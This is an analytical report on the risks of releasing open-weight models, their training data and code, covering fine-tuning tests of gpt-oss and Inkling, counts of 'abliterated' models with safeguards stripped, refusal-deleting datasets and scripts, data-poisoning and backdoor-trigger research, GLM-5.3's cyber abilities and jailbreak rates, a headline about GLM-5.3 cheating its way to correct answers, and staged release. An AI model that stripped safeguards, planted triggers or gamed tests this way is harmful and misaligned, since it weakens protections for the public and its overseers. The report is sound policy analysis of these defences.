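OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" danger level, at which a model could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to the biological abilities of open models. The maliciously fine-tuned version's lead was clearest on the unpublished protocols, but the ordinary version also beat competing models there, so the fine-tuning does not explain that lead.

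To improve the model's hacking, the team trained it on 264 puzzles from security competitions, in which players break into deliberately vulnerable systems, but this barely helped. Every version of gpt-oss scored at or below o3, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The failures mostly came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too soon, which more hacking data would not fix. But these results come from mid-2025 models and are weak evidence about the stronger ones that developers have published since.

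The comparison probably overstates how dangerous gpt-oss was relative to its rivals, because Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the other open models or give them the same tools. But they may have underestimated what an attacker could get out of gpt-oss, because their specialist datasets were small and their tools simple. They also suggest that further pretraining might have made the model more capable, for example if it included the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out.

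That possibility gives OpenAI a reason to keep the removed documents private, even if it releases the rest of the dataset. Without them, an attacker would have to find equivalents, but further training on 10 billion tokens would cost only a few thousand dollars, as in the example above.

An attacker with several million dollars could rent enough chips to repeat the original training of gpt-oss-120b, but would mainly lack the data, code and expertise. Withholding the data and code therefore hinders this attacker. However, the attacker can already download the finished model, and would gain from retraining it only if the developer had left something out of the model that cheaper methods could not restore.

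METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's method before the release and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI said it had adopted nine. METR considered six urgent and was satisfied with OpenAI's response to five of those six. In the sixth, METR asked for clear criteria for rating a model "High". OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but it did not disclose them, so outsiders cannot tell how close gpt-oss came to them. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI's approval to publish, and it removed one reference to an unpublished draft at the company's request. METR says its conclusions did not change.

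METR was also not asked to consider attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, or a legitimate biology company that retrains the model extensively and publishes the result. These are among the few cases where the original data and code could make a real difference.

### The Inkling tests

Thinking Machines followed a similar approach with Inkling, released in July 2026, and a smaller version. It tested the models itself for dangerous knowledge and for the ability to apply it in realistic settings. Four outside organisations also tested the models before release. FAR.AI examined weapons-related and hacking abilities, Apollo Research looked for deception and sabotage, Scale AI looked for general misuse, and Handshake AI tested how the models treated vulnerable users.

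Thinking Machines then fine-tuned copies of both models to comply with harmful requests and repeated its tests of weapons-related and hacking abilities. It reports that these copies offered no new help with such tasks and remained comparable to existing open-weight models.

This is weaker evidence than OpenAI provided. Thinking Machines describes training the models to stop refusing, but not training them to be better at biology or hacking, as Wallace and colleagues did. It also published no scores for the altered copies, so readers cannot judge how close the comparison was. The model card still supports the claim that stronger open models already existed. For example, on a test of using a computer through typed commands, Inkling scored 63.8% and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 82.7%.

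Both companies measured the risk of their models with safeguards removed and compared it with the risk from existing open-weight models. This is a sound way to decide whether to publish weights. Both withheld most of their training data and code, but neither tested what an attacker could do with that material in addition to the weights. Their results therefore provide no direct evidence that withholding it made the releases safer.

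### When published data or code does help

A dataset can cause harm without any model. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) examined LAION-5B, a public list of links to more than 5 billion captioned images, and found 3,226 entries that probably led to child sexual abuse images. This was less than one entry in a million, but anyone who had downloaded the whole collection was likely to possess illegal images. The list's publisher withdrew it and later released a cleaned version. Keeping the list private would have avoided exposing these links to the public, but it would also have prevented Thiel from finding them.

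Specialist collections of dangerous technical material are harder to replace than text from public websites. Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of their biology datasets probably took more expertise than a novice would have. They described their method only in outline and kept the fine-tuned weights private. A developer could withhold a small collection like this and still publish the rest of its training data.

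Private information can also harm people directly, and a searchable dataset gathers it in one place. Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, audited a popular web-scraped dataset and found a significant amount of personal information that remained after attempts to remove it. They did not show that anyone had used it for fraud or stalking. Much of the information was already online, so withholding a dataset like this one protects people less than withholding private chatbot conversations would.

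Publishing a dataset's sources can help someone tamper with models trained on it later. Some datasets are lists of web addresses, and anyone who trains on them must download the pages again. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker could buy expired web domains on such a list and change what later users would download. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of either of two large image datasets. The attack requires the list, so publishing it creates a real risk. A developer can reduce that risk without withholding the list by publishing a digital fingerprint of each file, which lets users reject any file that has changed. Publishing the files themselves also avoids the problem.

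Later work suggests that an attacker may need very few documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted a hidden trigger in language models with about 250 documents. The number stayed roughly the same for models from 600 million to 13 billion weights, even though the larger models trained on far more text. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, so the experiment does not show that dangerous behaviour would be as easy to plant. But it suggests that an attacker could do without a full list of sources by placing text on a few popular sites that most developers are likely to use. Keeping the list secret would then offer limited protection, and only to models not yet trained.

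The data and code are most valuable to a state or company that wants to build a rival model. The two students who replicated GPT-2 trained ten versions, and a complete recipe might have spared them most of that computing. At the scale of the 70-billion-weight example, each unnecessary full run would waste almost $9 million, though experienced teams would test most changes on smaller models first.

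Rivals can also learn from weights alone. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines used data generated by existing open models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in the final phase of training Inkling. It needed only working models to do this. Withholding training data and code would do more to slow a rival that wanted to repeat or improve the pretraining, but an organisation that can afford such a run usually has its own engineers and data.

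## What the record of misuse shows

If misusers rarely need training data or code, we would expect people to misuse fully open models no more often than weights-only models of similar quality and popularity. Testing this directly would require each model's misuse rate, which is the number of harmful uses divided by the total number of uses. Nobody knows either number for downloadable models.

### Why nobody knows the rate

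Harmful uses of downloaded models are hard to count because the models run on users' own computers, often offline. Their developers cannot see what people ask them, as NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* explains. A company that hosts its model can at least count the accounts it bans. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, OpenAI would probably detect and ban a hacker who used ChatGPT, but no provider can see one who runs Z.ai's GLM-5.2 locally. Hosted models could therefore have more recorded misuse than downloadable ones even if people misuse them less.

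Total use is just as uncertain, and downloads are a poor measure of it. According to *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), most people get open models from Hugging Face, which counts any request for a model's files as a download. Software tests that repeatedly fetch a small model inflate its total, while a company that downloads a model once adds only one, even if it serves the model to thousands of customers. Pythia-160m, a tiny research model, had 13.4 million downloads by May 2026, though few people would choose it as an assistant. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) points out that Hugging Face also does not publish downloads per user, and someone who rents a new machine may have to download the same model again.

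Researchers have instead counted what they can see: modified models, the applications built on them, and incidents that somebody reported.

### Models with their safeguards removed

*Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025) puts the number of models on Hugging Face with labels such as "uncensored" or "abliterated" at about 7,000, based on a search for those two words. "Abliterated" means that the weights have been edited to suppress refusals, without further training.

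Three studies searched more widely. Sokhansanj looked for about 18 terms, including "unsafe" and "roleplay". In *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), Lin, Li and colleagues trained a program to infer whether a model lacks safeguards, using its description and the models and datasets it was built from. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), 10a Labs, an AI security company, used GPT-5 to sort its search results.

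| Count | Collected | What it includes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | To July 2025 | Models classified as lacking safeguards, whether or not anyone removed them | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | To September 2025 | Repositories (model pages) whose names, tags or descriptions match the search terms | 8,608 |
| Casper | November 2025 | Search results for two words | About 7,000 |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | Stripped models, compressed copies, mixtures of models, and harmful datasets | 12,360 |
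| NPR | May 2026 | Models labelled "abliterated" | Over 6,000 |

These counts overlap, so they shouldn't be added together, and they overstate how many different stripped models exist. Only 3,471 of the 12,360 repositories that 10a Labs found were original stripped models, while 8,164 were compressed copies that run on cheaper hardware. Other people made about 1,800 copies of one account's 192 originals. Nobody checked GPT-5's sorting by hand. Lin and colleagues' total includes some unmodified models. One of these, Mistral-7B-v0.1, had no safeguards to remove and was their most downloaded entry, with about 20 million downloads.

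The labels usually reflect a real difference in behavior. Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 modified models and 5 unmodified ones. On average, the modified models complied with 80.0% of the requests and the unmodified ones with 19.2%.

The number of stripped models has grown quickly, partly because stripping them has become easier. In late 2025 a tool called Heretic reduced the job to a single command. By 10a Labs' count, people published about 89 original stripped models a month before its release and about 338 a month afterwards. This does not show that the number of people with harmful aims also nearly quadrupled.

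Stripped models are still a small part of what people download. The repositories in Sokhansanj's collection had 43.1 million downloads in total, though figures were missing for about a tenth of them. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a single ordinary model, had 38.4 million.

How people make these models bears more directly on the value of withholding data and code. Lin and colleagues found 562 models whose descriptions gave the training method. The makers of 523 had trained only a small set of weights, which is the cheapest kind of fine-tuning. The makers of another 27 had fine-tuned all the weights, and the makers of the remaining 12, about 2% of the total, had trained a model rather than fine-tuning one. A developer's pretraining data and code would help that last group most.

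Published post-training data may have helped more. Some people take a public collection of example conversations, delete every refusal, and train a model on the rest, so that it learns to act as an assistant without learning to refuse. Lin and colleagues identified 161 datasets without refusals and 183 models trained on such data. They also found eight scripts that automate the deletion by searching for phrases such as "As an AI language model, I cannot". Published data can therefore help people remove safeguards, but many such datasets are already public, so one more developer's examples would add little unless they were much better than the rest.

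### Applications, abuse images and attacks

Security researchers and criminals can both use uncensored models, so several studies examined what people build with them. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend uncensored models. It classified 411, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, including tools for hacking, fraud and writing malware. The rest could serve legitimate or malicious purposes. Lin and colleagues reviewed 229 applications by hand and judged that only 14, or 6%, were designed for malicious services, all for erotic role-play or storytelling.

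The difference between 25% and 6% is probably due partly to different definitions and search methods, and partly to the passage of time. Both figures describe published programs, not what people did with them, so neither is a misuse rate. Each program counts once, whether it is a popular chatbot or a malware generator that nobody runs, and competent criminals have little reason to put working tools on GitHub.

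Lin and colleagues also found 52 commercial websites running on uncensored open models. Of these, 37 offered erotic role-play and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code. One role-play site, Muah.AI, had more than 14,000 active users, and reports had linked it to prompts involving child sexual abuse. On three criminal forums, the team found 32 listings that mentioned uncensored models. Twenty advertised applications, and in the other 12, experienced users explained how to build one.

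The clearest evidence of harm concerns images. According to Casper, the Internet Watch Foundation has observed that offenders prefer open models for making child sexual abuse images because these models let them work offline with little risk of moderation or detection. Casper and colleagues describe modified open-weight image generators as the most common tools for making such material. Investigators can find these images online without seeing the offender's computer, so this misuse is easier to observe than most. However, this evidence compares open models with closed ones, so it does not show whether offenders would have been worse off if the developers had published only the weights.

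Evidence about other crimes is mostly anecdotal. NPR reports that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on Trump Tower. On a cybercrime forum, someone recommended Heretic to a user who wanted to make scam calls with AI. A security consultant told Axios that after Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, hackers on Russian-language forums discussed how easily they could get around its safeguards. He also said that much of the AI-written malware researchers had seen in real attacks was not very good.

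The most serious recorded case is an attack on Taiwan's government in July 2026. Dream, an Israeli security company, uncovered the campaign, whose targets included the justice ministry and the nuclear safety agency (Ynetnews, *Taiwan confirms AI-driven attack after Israeli firm investigation*, 2026). Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed that overseas hackers had used AI agents (Focus Taiwan, *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites*, 2026) and said the agencies had successfully "handled" the incident (AsiaOne, *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign*, 2026). Tom's Hardware reported that the hackers had suspected links to China.

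TechRadar's *World-first autonomous ‘end-to-end’ AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers* reports that eight AI models assembled the hacking tool and calls the attack "fully open source". That phrase could refer to weights-only models or to the software that lets a model run commands. The case is good evidence that capable attackers use openly available AI tools, but not that they used anyone's training data.

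### Fully open models against weights-only models

None of these studies isolates the effect of publishing training data and code. Some give counts by model family, and the largest are for families released as weights only. Sokhansanj found 4,386 modified repositories based on Llama and 1,525 based on the second and third generations of Qwen. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, reports hundreds of stripped versions of gpt-oss.

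The evidence for fully open models consists of scattered cases. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Young (2026) looked for stripped versions that other people had made of the eight larger models in his study. He found at least one for every model except OLMo-2-32B, and he found one for that model's successor, Olmo-3.1-32B. Lin and colleagues describe HitlerGPT, a program that imitates Hitler, made by fine-tuning a small Pythia model on his speeches, books and letters. They also report that WormGPT, a tool sold to criminals, ran on GPT-J, an early EleutherAI model.

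| Family | Kind of release | Recorded modification or misuse | According to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Weights-only | 4,386 modified repositories | Sokhansanj |
| Qwen 2 and 3 | Weights-only | 1,525 modified repositories | Sokhansanj |
| Mistral | Weights-only | 1,158 uncensored models with its architecture | Lin and colleagues |
| gpt-oss | Weights-only | Hundreds of stripped versions | Özcan and colleagues |
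| GLM | Weights-only | Hackers' discussion of GLM-5.2 | Axios |
| OLMo | Fully open | A stripped version of Olmo-3.1-32B, none found of OLMo-2-32B | Young |
| Pythia | Fully open | HitlerGPT | Lin and colleagues |
| GPT-J | Fully open | WormGPT | Lin and colleagues |

Apertus is missing because it came out in September 2025, the month Sokhansanj stopped collecting data. Several differences between the families besides openness could explain why the table appears to show less misuse of fully open models.

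Popularity is the most obvious possible reason that some models are misused more than others. By Lambert and Brand's count, people had downloaded Qwen models 942.1 million times and Llama models 476.0 million times by March 2026. The Allen Institute's models had 14.8 million downloads from August 2025. 10a Labs thinks that people who strip safeguards from models choose Qwen mainly because it is widely used.

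Dividing by downloads does not solve the problem. In September 2025 the Llama and Qwen families had almost the same number of downloads, 323.7 million and 325.4 million. Using Sokhansanj's counts from the same month, Llama had 13.5 modified repositories per million downloads and Qwen had 4.7. Both families are weights-only, so this almost threefold difference must come from something other than the publication of data. Llama had been popular for longer, and Sokhansanj's method may have assigned some other developers' models to it because they share its architecture.

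At those two rates, 14.8 million downloads would result in 70 to 200 modified repositories. Openness would be a likely explanation only if OLMo's count fell well outside that range, and even then other causes would be possible.

Between OLMo 2 and Olmo 3, the 32-billion-weight base model's average score rose from 53.9 to 69.7 in maths and from 20.5 to 39.7 in code, according to Ettinger and colleagues. Both generations are fully open, yet Young found a stripped version of only the newer one. Its greater capability could explain this, but so could the arrival of Heretic between the two releases, or chance.

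Some models, such as the base models Pythia and GPT-J, also have no safeguards to remove, so a search for "uncensored" versions will understate how easily people can misuse them. Lin and colleagues' method has the opposite effect, because it counts such models as uncensored in their original form. Four of the ten most downloaded models on their list come from EleutherAI, which published its training data. These four are on the list because EleutherAI released them before refusal training became common, so their presence doesn't show that fully open models are especially prone to misuse.

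Convenience also matters. Dolphin, a family of uncensored models built on Llama, Mistral and others, powers 30% of the applications that 10a Labs found. The company attributes this mainly to Ollama, a program for running models locally, which lets users install Dolphin with one command. A few prolific accounts can also change a family's total by choosing which models to strip or copy.

Weights-only release has not prevented people from removing safeguards from models on a large scale. WormGPT and HitlerGPT show that people misuse fully open models too, but in both cases the weights alone would have been enough. The record therefore does not show whether publishing data and code increases misuse.

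### What the absence of incidents can show

Developers sometimes cite a lack of reported misuse as evidence that a release was safe. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely misuse was to be detected and reported.

If incidents happen independently and an average of *m* become known over some period, the chance that none becomes known is e^(−*m*), which is about 5% when *m* is 3. Someone who sees no incidents over that period can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the expected number of known incidents was no more than about 3.

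Most incidents may stay hidden, however. If a fraction *p* of them comes to light, the upper limit for all incidents, seen and unseen, is:

upper limit ≈ 3 ÷ *p*

| Share of incidents that come to light | Upper limit when nobody has seen any |
|---|---|
| All | 3 |
| One in five | 15 |
| One in twenty | 60 |
| One in a hundred | 300 |

OpenAI saw no large-scale misuse of GPT-2 during the model's staged release. If it would have noticed one such incident in twenty, as many as 60 could have happened. The share it would have noticed surely differed between groups. The upper limit is 15 for amateur operations if OpenAI would have noticed one in five, and 300 for government-backed operations if it would have noticed one in a hundred. These fractions are illustrations, since nobody has measured the real ones. The limits would be higher if one group ran many operations and investigators tended to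 discover all of them or none.

The same arithmetic shows why seeing no incidents is poor evidence of whether staging worked. Suppose that publishing GPT-2 all at once would have led to 40 incidents, that staging cut this to 20, and that one in twenty came to light. OpenAI would then have expected to see two incidents without staging and one with it. The chance of seeing none would have been 14% without staging and 37% with it, so seeing none would be only weak evidence that staging halved misuse. If GPT-2 would have led to just two incidents with or without staging, OpenAI would very probably have seen none either way.

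A clean record for a fully open model would have the same weakness. Fewer people use these models, so even fewer incidents would probably become known.

### How researchers could measure the effect

A developer could train pairs of models matched in size, abilities, licence and refusal training, and publish both sets of weights on the same day. It would also publish the training data and code for one model in each pair, chosen at random. The two models would need different training data of similar quality, because otherwise the published dataset would also reveal what the other model was trained on. Researchers would then search for modified versions of each model in the same way for a year or more.

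Researchers should count original stripped models separately from copies, and record malicious applications and confirmed incidents. They would also need to look for new models trained from the published recipe. Data and code would help this kind of misuse most, but a search for versions of the original might miss these models because they can have different names.

There are enough stripped models to make such a study practical, but probably too few confirmed incidents. If withholding data halves the number of incidents, researchers would need to see roughly 50 for the models with published data and 25 for the others to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If one incident in twenty comes to light, about 1,000 and 500 would have to occur.

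A cheaper design would avoid training extra models by using developers that already intend to publish everything. They could release the weights of several models at once, then publish each model's data and code on a randomly chosen later date. If the data and code help misusers, the number of modified or abusive versions of each model should rise after that date. This design would miss any misuse that takes longer to develop than the gap between the dates. It would also test only fully open models, which still trail the best weights-only ones, so a finding of no effect might not hold for a model that well-funded attackers would want to rebuild.

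## What a delay buys

Delaying the release of a model's weights can reduce misuse in two ways. It postpones any misuse of the weights, and it gives defenders time to fix weaknesses that the model would help attackers exploit. Both require the developer to keep the weights private until the planned date.

In February 2023, Meta announced its first LLaMA models and gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the forum 4chan, and after that anyone could download them. Every recipient could copy the files, so the risk of a leak grew with the number of recipients. If 1,000 people each independently have a one-in-1,000 chance of leaking a file, the chance that at least one of them does so is about 63%. With 20 recipients, it is about 2%. Structured access, which lets people use a model without receiving its weights, avoids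 this problem as long as nobody steals the weights. Z.ai took this approach with GLM-5.3 in 2026.

### Z.ai's two weeks

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August and promised to release the weights in about two weeks, after it had finished its security assessments and strengthened its safeguards. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that a researcher at Concordia AI, which later became Z.ai's co-author, said he knew of no Chinese lab that had previously cited safety publicly as a reason to delay releasing weights.

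Z.ai was worried about GLM-5.3's skill at attacking software. The model had the same base as GLM-5.2, whose weights were already public, but had received more post-training. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the company put the model in simulated workspaces and rewarded it for finding security flaws. The model got better at finding flaws, but improved even more at turning them into working attacks. Z.ai wrote in its model card for *GLM-5.3* that this ability "developed faster than we expected".

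The table gives Z.ai's figures. Mythos 5 is a version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic offers it only to vetted organisations.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding flaws in code and confirming them | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench: turning known flaws into attacks | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym: attack tasks completed in two hours | 29 | 105 | 181 |
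| ExploitGym: attack tasks completed in six hours | 39 | 130 | 247 |

Tse and colleagues report that Z.ai first had vetted security partners evaluate the model in settings it controlled, then offered wider hosted access, and published the weights last. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) lists the outside testers, who included researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and security companies such as Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. Together they found 2,436 verified flaws in 269 software projects. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* credits these discoveries to Z.ai's GLM models in general, so earlier models may have found some of them.

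Z.ai announced these results on the day of the launch, so at least some testers had started work before the official two-week delay began. Most of the people who maintain the affected software had much less time. Z.ai keeps a public ledger of the flaws, and news.baeke.info (2026) reported in its account of the launch that 53 had been disclosed and 2,383 were under embargo, meaning that the finders keep the details secret, usually while someone prepares a fix. An embargo stops attackers from reading about a flaw, but they could still find it with the same model, which anyone could download by the end of August.

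### What changed before the weights came out

Z.ai said it had trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks and added one system to screen risky requests and another to monitor the model's work. It also planned to restrict the most sensitive cybersecurity functions to verified users. Only the training carries over to a downloaded copy. Z.ai in effect acknowledged this on launch day, when it said it would not be able to control how people modified or used the weights.

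It is hard to tell how much two more weeks of hardening added to that training. The model card published with the weights describes no safeguards and gives no refusal rates from before and after the hardening. Its scores on the three attack benchmarks are the same ones Z.ai announced at launch, so they give no sign that the company made the published version less capable of attacks. In *More refusals than 5.2*, a comment on the model's download page, one user complained that GLM-5.3 refused more often than its predecessor. The extra refusals might come from the hardening or from training that Z.ai had done before the launch.

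Tests of the published weights are more informative. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the security research company Irregular asked the officially released version to carry out 13 simulated attacks, and it refused none of them. Whatever Z.ai changed did not stop the model from attempting multistage attacks at a tester's request.

Z.ai kept the training data private throughout, which may have made the two-week delay somewhat more effective. Anyone could already download GLM-5.2, and the new model's skills came entirely from further training on the same base. If Z.ai had published its practice tasks and reward code on 14 August, a well-funded group could have started training the older model the same way. Finishing in two weeks would have been hard, but over a delay of several months, withholding this material could have mattered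 a good deal. Once the new model's weights were public, a misuser had no need to repeat the training.

### What outside examiners found, and when

On 17 September the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its assessment, which ranked GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026), published on 29 September, reported that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. GLM-5.3 also produced 50 complete exploits (working attacks) in 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview.

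Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells hosted access, so it benefits if customers and governments come to see open weights as dangerous. Its comparison of safeguards also favours hosted models, which can rely on filters. The exact bypass rate matters little when people can fine-tune the refusals away. The exploit count matters more, and findings from organisations that do not sell rival models support it. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of its 13 attack scenarios at least once, the best result it had recorded for an open-weight model. The model's actions in these scenarios included getting from a single compromised application to internal services, coordinating work across several machines, and writing and repairing its own tools. On 30 October Japan's AI Safety Institute put the model's ability to write attack code at more than twice its predecessor's, according to *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超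 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) in the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞.

Irregular's work also suggests discounting some scores for finding flaws. In a separate test, Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs it examined, the model had drawn on code memorized from training. A model that has memorized the correct version of a program can spot a planted change by comparison, but this won't help it find a flaw that has been in the program all along.

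All four assessments came out after the weights, too late for any of them to persuade Z.ai to wait longer. Two weeks is a short time for this kind of work. CAISI (2026) completed its full assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after Z.ai released the model on 16 June.

Outsiders can do a narrower evaluation faster. The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched its Kimi K3 model on 16 July and planned to release the weights by 27 July. The UK and US government AI institutes published a joint evaluation, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on 23 July. The institutes ran only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. In 41 ExploitBench tasks, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The most capable closed models achieved it in 20 tasks on average. But Kimi K3 did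 complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network in one of its ten attempts.

Moonshot planned to wait 11 days between its hosted launch and its weight release, not much less than the delay Z.ai presented as a safety measure. Z.ai's delay differed mainly in that security partners got early access and were asked to look for flaws, rather than in its length. Its benefit depends mostly on what those partners and the software's maintainers did with that access.

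### How much harm has followed

Three days after the launch, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman warned that open-weight models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI is a competitor, and its own models had broken into Hugging Face the month before. DeepLearning.AI suggested that the alarm might exceed the threat, citing Kimi K3's failure to achieve the most serious kind of exploit. This argument was reasonable in August, but later tests of GLM-5.3 have weakened it.

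Nathan Lambert, who co-wrote *The ATOM Report*, made a different objection on 6 October in *The cyber risk discourse is broken*. He argued that people had seen little serious harm despite the warnings. This is a fair challenge to anyone who predicted an immediate wave of attacks. But GLM-5.3's weights had been public for only about six weeks, and few victims learn which model an intruder used, if they learn that a model was involved at all.

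The record since then is mixed. The most serious known attack with openly available AI, the one on Taiwan's government, took place in July, before GLM-5.3 came out. More than 100,000 software flaws were recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. The security firm VulnCheck credits most of the increase to AI. It also found that the share of flaws that attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%, so attackers exploited about twice as many flaws as in 2025. These figures don't distinguish attacks that used open models from those that used closed models or no AI, so they neither confirm nor refute Lambert's view.

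Attackers already had GLM-5.2, which also makes it harder to credit the delay with reducing misuse. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that a privately run model of that level could already help criminals with many steps of an attack.

Delaying GLM-5.3 could prevent only the additional harm that its greater skill made possible.

### Mythos Preview and the patching backlog

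Anthropic gave defenders a much longer head start. Project Glasswing, its early-access scheme for Claude Mythos Preview, began on 7 April 2026, and Anthropic has never published the model's weights. Fasano and colleagues report that participants found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software.

Far fewer of these flaws have a confirmed fix. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) describes a critical review by VulnCheck of Anthropic's public ledger of AI-found flaws. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, so about 4% of the total had a recorded fix. The true share may be higher, since the ledger can be updated late and companies may fix their own products without the fix being recorded there.

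AI has made flaws much easier to find, but someone still has to confirm each report, write a fix that breaks nothing else and get users to install it. Uren (2026) notes in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the Linux kernel project disclosed 442 flaws in three days in July, and that people had probably found them with AI. Publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. Chmura (2026) predicted in April, in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, that attackers would increasingly exploit known flaws that users had not yet patched.

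### How much exposure a delay removes

A simple model shows how the length of a delay and the speed of patching combine. Suppose that defenders know about a set of flaws and that the unpatched exposure halves every 60 days. After a delay of *t* days:

remaining exposure = starting exposure × 2^(−*t*/60)

A two-week delay then removes about 15% of the exposure, and a nine-month delay like GPT-2's removes about 96%. If the rate of attacks is proportional to the remaining exposure, total harm falls by the same percentages.

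The developer's delay stops helping once attackers can get an equally capable model elsewhere, even though maintainers will continue patching. If that happens after five months, the gain stops at about 82%, even if the developer waits nine months.

The 60-day figure is an assumption, and the results change a great deal with it:

| Time for exposure to halve | Removed in two weeks | Removed in five months | Removed in nine months, with no equal model elsewhere |
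|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 28% | 97% | 99.8% |
| 60 days | 15% | 82% | 96% |
| 180 days | 5% | 44% | 65% |

Judging by Anthropic's ledger, even 180 days could be optimistic. If maintainers had known about the average flaw for three months when VulnCheck counted 4% of flaws as fixed, exposure would take roughly four years to halve. At that pace, a two-week delay would remove less than 1% of the exposure, and a five-month delay about 7%.

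The model doesn't account for maintainers' tendency to fix the most dangerous flaws first, which makes the early weeks of a delay more valuable than the formula implies. But it also omits flaws that defenders have not found, for which exposure doesn't shrink at all, and new ones that programmers keep adding.

The effect of a delay also depends on how long defenders have already been working. Defenders with access to Mythos Preview had been finding flaws for 129 days when Z.ai launched GLM-5.3. If exposure halves every 60 days, they would already have removed 77% of the original total. During Z.ai's two-week delay, they would have removed 15% of the rest, or about 3% of the original total.

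### How long before an equal model appears

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute, estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. The institute tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on 70 short tasks, ranging from those a technically minded novice could do to those that need an expert. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months before it.

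The institute also had the models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. The institute trusts this result less because it comes from fewer tests. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months, so the time available to defenders seems to have shrunk.

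CAISI also judged GLM-5.2's cyber skills similar to those of a closed model released four months earlier. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a gap of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, based on a combined score from the research organisation Epoch AI. The two organisations used different tests, so the larger gap does not necessarily mean that open models have fallen further behind. On Anthropic's exploit test, GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview less than five months after Anthropic announced that model.

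With a 60-day half-life, defenders could remove 75% of the exposure in a four-month gap and 91% in a seven-month gap. These are upper limits, reached only if defenders get the closed model on the day it appears and start patching at once.

Anthropic can benefit from keeping Mythos private only while open models lag behind closed ones. Z.ai could benefit from delaying a release only until another developer published equally capable weights, which could happen sooner. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 came out a month apart and tied on a general capability index, although GLM-5.3 was much better at building exploits. If Z.ai had waited five months, a competitor might well have caught up.

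A column in Lawfare concludes from this that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle" and that governments should focus on securing their systems. The argument is persuasive about the long run, but securing those systems takes time, and a delay can provide some until an equally capable model appears.

### When staging helps

Staged release is most useful when defenders get access before attackers do, have something specific to fix, and can fix much of it before the weights or an equal model become public. The four cases differ considerably on these points:

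| Release | Who had access first | What they could fix | Time before the public could get the weights or a similar model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Four research groups | No specific flaws, though platforms could prepare detectors | Four to seven months |
| LLaMA | Researchers who applied | No specific flaws | About a week |
| GLM-5.3 | Security partners | 2,436 known flaws | About two weeks from launch |
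| Claude Mythos Preview | Project Glasswing participants | More than 10,000 known flaws | Just under five months, if GLM-5.3 counts as similar |

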